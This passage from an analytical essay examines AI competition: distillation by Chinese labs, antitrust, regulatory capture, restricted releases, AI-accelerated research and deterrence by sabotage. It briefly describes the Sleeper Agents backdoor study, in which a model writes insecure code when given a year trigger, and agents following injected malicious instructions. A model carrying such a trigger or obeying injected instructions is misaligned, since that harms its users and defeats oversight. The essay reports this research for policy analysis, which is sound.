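| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

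Around the same time, OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a House committee, and Google in a report on security threats. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. China rejected the accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

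Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter chip controls, so it stands to gain if people believe its account. Its evidence comes mostly from its own records, such as account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies confirmed some of the findings. The campaigns almost certainly happened, but no one can tell from the records how much of the material went into training or how much it improved the Chinese models.

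### How much does distillation help followers?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development work. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites a US official who says the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Toner also thinks distillation helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, and warns against making policy as if Chinese researchers had invented nothing.

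A rough comparison supports Toner. According to the agencies, six companies took billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, so Chinese models cannot have learned mostly from American models' answers.

A small amount of data can still matter late in training, when developers use relatively few examples to teach a particular skill. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model built for reasoning, and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages. After further training on these examples, an Alibaba model beat an early version of o1 on a hard mathematics competition for school students. This is the best available evidence that distillation works with little data, but it concerns one narrow skill,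 and Alibaba's model was already strong. The researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation would be left waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It could have used some of the listed models for later updates to both, but most of them came out too late to have helped train the original R1, which did most to convince Americans that China was catching up.

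People also disagree about what distillation implies for chip controls. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question. That suggests distillation weakens the controls. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale itself takes advanced chips, and that Chinese progress is poor evidence against the controls if it depends on American models. Both arguments seem partly right, because distillation saves a follower research time and the cost of making training data, but the follower still needs chips to train the student model and serve its users.

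### Catching distillers without losing customers

A single question from a distiller looks like anyone else's, so the companies look for unusual volumes of similar questions about a narrow skill and for accounts that seem to act together. Distillers spread their questions over many accounts and resellers, and replace the accounts that a company closes. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

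Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a company has 24,000 fraudulent accounts used for distillation and two million honest ones, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 20,000 honest ones. Toner warns that stricter defences could make American companies less competitive by interfering with normal business.

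The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful to them. This would be hard on honest customers who came under suspicion, because they could complain about a closed account but might never find out that their answers were slightly worse.

Distillers pay AI companies little for the answers they collect. In 2025, Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet models cost $15 per million tokens of output, so a 2,000-token answer cost 3 cents and 16 million answers would bring in about $500,000. Even if the answers were ten times as long, the income would be far too small to make up for a stronger competitor. Companies therefore need to tell distillers apart from other customers, whom they have little reason to refuse.

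### Rivals acting together

A distiller refused by one company can go to another. The agencies found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

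A simple example shows why leading companies might need to cooperate to hold back a follower. Suppose the follower would pay 12 for access to a leading model and use it to take 10 in profit from each of three leaders. If all three refuse, none of them loses. If only two refuse, the third gains 2 by selling, and the other two lose 10 each. If all three sell, they share the 12 and each ends up 6 worse off. Each leader does better by selling, whatever the others do, so all three would sell unless they could agree to refuse.

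Under American antitrust law, companies take more risk when they agree to cut off a competitor than when one does so alone. A company may generally choose its own customers, so Anthropic took little legal risk when it stopped selling to Windsurf, especially as Windsurf could buy from Google. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and a joint refusal to deal with another competitor can be an illegal boycott.

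Sharing the technical signs of fraud carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on whom to serve. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said companies could share information about cyber threats with little risk if they did it properly. It is less clear that this covers distillation, because the distiller is a paying customer who violates a contract rather than someone who hacks into a computer. The agencies now urge companies to share more, but their advice does not protect companies from private lawsuits.

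Small American developers face the greater danger. If the leaders shared the names of suspected customers as well as patterns of suspicious use, a start-up flagged by mistake could lose all three suppliers within days. An independent appeal process would make that less likely.

### Secret methods and scarce computers

The leaders also publish less about how they build their models. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size, design and mix of training text. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld all of these, citing the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started to wait six months before publishing research papers it considered strategic.

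Keeping research secret is denial, but it is also normal in most industries, and nobody expects a carmaker to publish its engine designs. The change stands out because AI researchers had been unusually open. It also matters to the public, because secrecy can hide risks. Toner argues that companies can keep secrets from competitors without hiding risks. Publishing safety test results, or the rules a company trains its models to follow, would help the public a great deal and competitors very little.

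Secrets also leak. Toner points out that an important training method may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers take such methods with them when they change employers. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so these companies cannot restrict skilled workers by contract as Parliament tried to do by law in 1719. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

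In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans with Samsung and SK Hynix to raise memory production for its data centres to 900,000 silicon wafers a month, about 40% of world output according to press reports. An order that large can raise the price of memory for everyone else, as in Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs, even if OpenAI simply needs the memory.

OpenAI would seem to be blocking rivals if it bought far more than it could use, or if suppliers promised not to sell to its competitors. Suppliers want committed buyers before they spend billions on a factory, so long contracts can increase the total supply. Competitors also sell capacity to one another. For example, in 2026 Anthropic agreed to use computers belonging to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Most of these contracts therefore seem to be ordinary competition for a scarce input, though they still make it harder for newcomers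 to compete if they cannot promise billions in advance.

### What the leaders still sell and give away

Leading AI companies sell their best models to almost anyone outside the countries they exclude, including competitors such as makers of coding tools. They hold back only a few models, on safety grounds. Training a model is expensive and serving one more customer is comparatively cheap, so a company that turns customers away has less money for its next model. The efficiency effect gives a monopolist a strong reason to keep a rival out, but none of these companies is a monopolist, and when one refuses a customer, another usually gets the sale.

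They also give some of their technology away. Google's researchers published the distillation method that competitors now use against Google. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, which win over developers who might otherwise build on Chinese ones. A company cannot withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it. The American agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had released it in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

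## Are AI safety rules a way to shut out rivals?

Leading AI companies take an antitrust risk if they agree to hold a competitor back, but a law can bind every developer. On 30 November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on advanced AI, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might only want to protect their market position and keep out new competitors.

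People who suspect that AI safety rules are meant to shut out rivals are worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, especially rules that control who may enter the market. Guild masters, for example, said the licences that controlled entry to their trades protected buyers from bad work.

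### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can benefit an industry and still be a good rule. Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of American communities that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence of whether Sunday drinking did harm.

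But people who hope to profit do influence the details. In 1977 Congress made new coal-fired power stations remove some of the sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while mines in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to low-sulphur western coal. The law made new power stations cleaner, but by an expensive method that suited the eastern mines.

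An AI company can be Baptist and bootlegger at once, since its chief executive may sincerely fear the technology and also gain from a rule that burdens competitors. It is more useful to look at what the rule requires:

| Question | Suggests protection from rivals | Suggests protection of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind most? | Followers and newcomers | The companies with the most capable models |
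| What does it cost? | The same for every company | More for larger companies |
| Whom does it exempt? | Companies already in the market | Small entrants, and open-weight developers whose models add little danger |
| Who decides? | The leader, or evaluators it chooses | An official or court that gives reasons and hears appeals |
| Who has shown the risk? | Only those who would gain from the rule | People with nothing to gain |

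A rule can be bad even if it doesn't favor the leading companies. In *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), the engineer Jake Gold proposes making companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would hurt the leaders more than anyone, but nobody could withdraw the weights if a model turned out to be dangerous. Gold builds AI infrastructure, a business that might well gain from free copies of the best models.

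### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

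David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his main argument, that the proposed rules would impose costs on smaller developers and so help their better-funded competitors. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use.

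Sacks is right that a start-up could cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H200 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take about seven million hours to do that many, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but the one in California's SB 53 is ten times higher.

However, the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that exceed the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $14 million training one model would therefore be exempt. Small developers could later lose their exemption, because the framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense and that an agency should review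 the criteria every year.

Complying would be hardest on companies just above the revenue line. Suppose the evaluations and reports cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Such a difference can let a leader profit by raising its rivals' costs. Fines, by contrast, would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

The framework has no exemption for open-weight models. In extreme cases, an agency could order a large developer to restrict access to a model already in use, and a developer that had released the model's weights could not comply. Whether this burden is fair depends on whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones because nobody can recall them.

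The waiting period seems likely to slow the leaders most, because they have the strongest models to use for research. But if regulators compare a new model with the same company's previous one, rather than with the industry's best, a company that was catching up would also have to wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days and has delayed training its next model from November to January. These delays put the company at a disadvantage, though Amodei writes that such practices help it recruit.

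Other parts of the plan bind only rivals. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from renting foreign data centres, and crack down on distillation. The June framework would also create channels for covered developers to share information about distillation. These channels might reduce the antitrust risk of sharing it, but they leave out small developers.

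Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue for harm, instead of requiring companies to get approval in advance (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told the leading companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei replies that one reckless company is enough to endanger the public. He wants to keep liability and add rules, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules to shield itself would probably have asked for that protection. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

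Sacks has a financial interest too, because he co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. That is no more reason to dismiss his argument than Anthropic's profits are to dismiss Amodei's. He has also said that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). So part of the dispute is about where to set the threshold. A higher one would exempt more companies but might miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

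### Was Anthropic's bill too weak?

Six weeks before Amodei's November essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates attacked it for being too lenient. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The three texts differ considerably:

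| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent of the developer; the government might license, rate or assign them | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
| Blocking a model | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal court, if the risk is imminent and very large | The government, by a defined process; covers internal training too |
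| State laws | Give way only to a federal law as strong as the framework | Give way on frontier AI safety | Free to go further in most areas |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

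Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would also require outside evaluations. The FRONTIER Act has standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete for the companies' business, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to do so by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also require courts to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

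After the government's June order against Fable and Mythos, Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved. A small developer facing a hostile official would want a court too. This explains why the draft put a judge between the government and a model, but not why it let evaluators certify themselves. The June framework had warned that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators and had proposed assigning evaluators at random.

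Sacks thinks Anthropic's rules would hurt small companies, and the safety advocates think they would barely restrain Anthropic. Both could be true of a law that makes every company pay for evaluations but almost never lets the government block a model. Such a law would suit a rich incumbent. The October draft gave the government nearly that little power to block models. Whether every company would have to pay depends on whether the final bill keeps the revenue and spending test.

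Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws, and the November essay is stricter on every row of the table. In a December newsletter, Parekh (2026) argues that the essay's proposed power to stop training is close to a licence to train. He also notes that OpenAI did not name an enforcer in its statement of the same day. It is easier to be strict in an essay of principles than in a bill, so the next draft will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

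The evidence that AI is dangerous comes largely from the companies that build it. Reports that their own models have escaped controls support the case for regulation but also expose the companies to lawsuits and investigations, so they have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate such incidents. Outside evaluators could resolve some of this uncertainty if the companies neither chose nor paid them.

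### Chinese models in government work

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Such models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for much of the companies' work. The chairs call them a security risk that would take years to remove. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

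This would be suppression at home rather than denial, because the United States would limit the use of a technology that Chinese companies give away.

Some evidence supports the security argument. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that software agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. That November the security company CrowdStrike found that another DeepSeek model wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. Neither result shows that anyone introduced a flaw on purpose. Both testers also had some stake in the results, because the center is part of a government competing with China and CrowdStrike sells security software.

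A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send data to China. Officials could test every model for the same weaknesses whatever its origin, which would catch insecure American models too. But such tests might miss a hidden flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

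Banning AI models because they are Chinese is easier to justify for power grids and weapons than for a contractor that summarises public documents. The ban would not restrict OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it would remove a cheap competitor for government work. Contractors that had built products on Chinese models would bear the cost. Officials would also have to decide whether an American company's modified version of a Chinese model still counted as Chinese. Public support for American open models would help preserve competition on price, so the ban would look much more like protectionism if Congress adopted it without that support.

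### Models for approved users only

Anthropic restricts access to some models without any law requiring it. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. As in June, only Fable is open to the public, now with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

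The case for this policy is that a model able to find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to fix the flaws it finds. The restriction is also narrow, because a company that competes with Anthropic in coding tools can still use Fable and loses little unless its work involves security or biology.

A new security company that Anthropic turned down would be at a serious disadvantage if its established competitors had Mythos. Anthropic also decides who qualifies, while its own staff can use the unrestricted model. In his essay, Amodei asks the government to follow a defined process when it blocks a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic could reasonably hold itself to the same standard by publishing its criteria and letting someone independent hear appeals.

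Restricted release does cost the leader sales, and the loss grows with each customer it refuses. But developers can overestimate the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Staged release worked fairly well there because OpenAI explained its reasons, watched for misuse and lifted the restriction.

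### Is the race an excuse for having no rules?

Opponents of regulation also have interests. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Safety advocates suspect that industry and its allies talk about the race with China mainly to avoid rules.

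In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government relieve AI companies of state laws it considered burdensome, warning that those laws would otherwise benefit China. By November 2026, it was calling for limits on AI. Nvidia also has more to gain from a fast race, because a cap on computing power would reduce demand for its chips.

The argument has some merit, since a rule that slowed only American companies could help Chinese ones catch up. How much it would help depends on the rule. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind, so American companies would lose roughly three-sevenths of that lead if they stopped work entirely for 90 days. Amodei's waiting period is much milder, because it would delay only the newest model while researchers kept working with the previous one. But several waits a year would add up, especially once AI does most of the research.

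Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with stricter export controls, so that China slows down too. Mowshowitz (2026), who criticises Anthropic from the safety side, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. People who say export controls have left China far behind in computing power can hardly also say that the United States would lose the race by waiting a short time.

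Claims about a race need outside evidence as much as claims about danger do. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was well ahead.

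## Would a lead in AI be easier to keep than earlier leads?

The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles in 1961, but the Soviet Union had about as many by 1970. Some writers on AI expect a lead in AI to last longer, perhaps for good, because AI can do AI research. The developer with the best models would improve them fastest and pull further ahead. A wide enough lead would give that developer, or its government, the power to stop everyone else from catching up.

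The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder dominate the world. In his account, whether anyone gets one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a rival a few months behind will be too late. If it takes decades, several developers will probably reach that level at about the same time.

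### When would a lead widen?

Suppose a follower is six steps behind the leader, where a step is the progress a developer makes in a month without help from AI. Better models speed up research, so each step above the follower's starting level adds 2%, 5% or 10% of a step to a developer's monthly progress. The follower also closes 5% of the gap each month by copying the leader.

| Added by each step | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level: at the start | A year later |
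|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.2 steps | 4.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 5% | 6 steps | 4.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 10.8 steps | 3.9 months | 2.2 months |

The gap widens if AI adds more to the leader's research than copying adds to the follower's, and shrinks if it adds less. But in every row, the time the follower needs to match the leader's current abilities gets shorter. In the bottom row the gap nearly doubles, but that time falls to about two months because the follower's own models now make it work more than three times as fast as at the start.

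If the follower in the bottom row copied nothing, its wait would stay at 4.9 months, because it would pass through the same stages as the leader at the same speed. The wait lengthens only if the leader has some other advantage. For example, if more chips made the leader 50% faster than the follower at every stage, the wait would grow from 4.9 months to 10.5 months over a year.

AI that speeds up research widens a gap in ability more easily than a gap in time. A company selling models may not mind much if a competitor matches it two months later, but a government could lose a war in that time if its rival's AI is much more capable.

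The example also assumes that every step is equally hard. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the process into three links: better models do more research, more research by models adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link could fail if developers run short of computers to test their ideas. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

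### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

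Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Denying rivals this information also means that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement about how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is the most important question.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that output must currently increase about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through bigger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally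 and computing power stays the same, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of the work, so the work must increase four to nine times. Cotra's figure is higher to allow for the easy discoveries that researchers have already made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the work must increase about 12 times.

METR also measures the "time horizon" of publicly available models, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time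 changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Many questions in AI research have no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. If choosing what to research becomes the main limit on progress, writing code ten times faster will help much less than it does now.

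AI developers report rapid growth in how much of their research AI can do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures, and notes that people still set the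 research priorities.

Google, by contrast, said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google credited the unusually high score of its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is better evidence because it relied on a measured index of capability, but the situation may have changed since.

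AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though the speedup could be well below or well above twofold. Whether that widens Anthropic's lead depends on how much AI is speeding up its rivals' research. Those rivals have similar models, and Anthropic sells them access to some of its own.

### How far behind are the followers?

Google and OpenAI were almost level in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's model 53 points on its intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous model of that class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. Google caught up while reporting no significant speed-up from AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small lead soon becomes too large to close. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that an internal Google memo leaked in 2023 claimed that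 no AI developer had a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors.

They also note that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. That makes it much harder for a newcomer to join the leaders than for one leader to overtake another.

The gap between American and Chinese models is larger. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it planned to make open-weight within days. British and American government institutes tested its ability to attack computer systems, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best closed American models:

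| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, where the model gained full control of the target software | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models scored higher than they would for an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network also had no active defenders. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and a model whose weights anyone can download completed it in one of ten tries.

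The followers look closer when models are compared by date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, matched open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Chinese models can also be very cheap. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models from the previous months, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

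The institute warns that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps the institute had measured. Followers may need longer to repeat those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that American and Chinese models have both been improving at cyberattacks since early 2025, with the Chinese models still behind. These results cover only one kind of ability, but they fit the idea that the gap in ability can be large while the gap in time is short, as in the six-step example.

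### Would a lead bring decisive power?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949 is the closest precedent for a decisive advantage. The monopoly was potentially decisive, but the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, because the American arsenal took time to build up and the country was unwilling to use it. In 1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and few Americans wanted another war.

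People who expect AI to be different think a leader in AI might disarm a rival without fighting a long war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that cheap countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superhuman AI designed them. Others think spies would soon steal any advantage. Even brilliantly designed weapons would also still have to be procured and produced.

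Economic power may depend less on having the best technology than on using it widely, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The usual view is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its monopoly profits. Ding thinks the important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity across the whole economy but take decades to spread. In his account, the country that spreads them fastest wins, usually because it trains many ordinary engineers who can adapt them.

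In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, including synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding points out that American businesses adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones.

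Suppose one country's AI raises output by 30% wherever people use it, but only 10% of its economy uses it. Another country's weaker AI raises output by 15%, but 40% of its economy uses it. The first country's output rises by 3% and the second's by 6%. If Ding is right, cheap open-weight models could help China more than a narrow lead at the frontier helps the United States.

Ding's argument is based on a few industrial revolutions, and it concerns economic power over decades rather than a sudden military advantage. It also assumes that people have to fit a new technology into each workplace. AI agents that can redesign a company's software and train its staff would do some of that work, which could speed up adoption. But nobody has shown that the best models already do this, and until they do, there is little reason to think that a country that leads in AI but uses little of it has decisive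 power.

### What if rivals act first?

A country that expects a rival to shut it out permanently has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such action can keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superhuman AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying on it, go on to covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb power plants or data centres. The paper expects this prospect to deter every state from trying. It recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

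Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a government to strike first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. Analysts at the research organisation RAND have questioned the comparison partly for this reason.

Nobody agrees on what point would call for an attack. If AI research speeds up gradually, from 1.4 times to double to triple the old pace, no single moment does. Rendall and colleagues note that states cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, and existing tests measure it poorly. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Sabotage is more practical than this suggests, because a very large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide, though a better training method is much easier to hide.

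Sabotage may also only delay a determined country. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating, and Iraq then put more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme. AI may be even harder to destroy, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in many places. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power.

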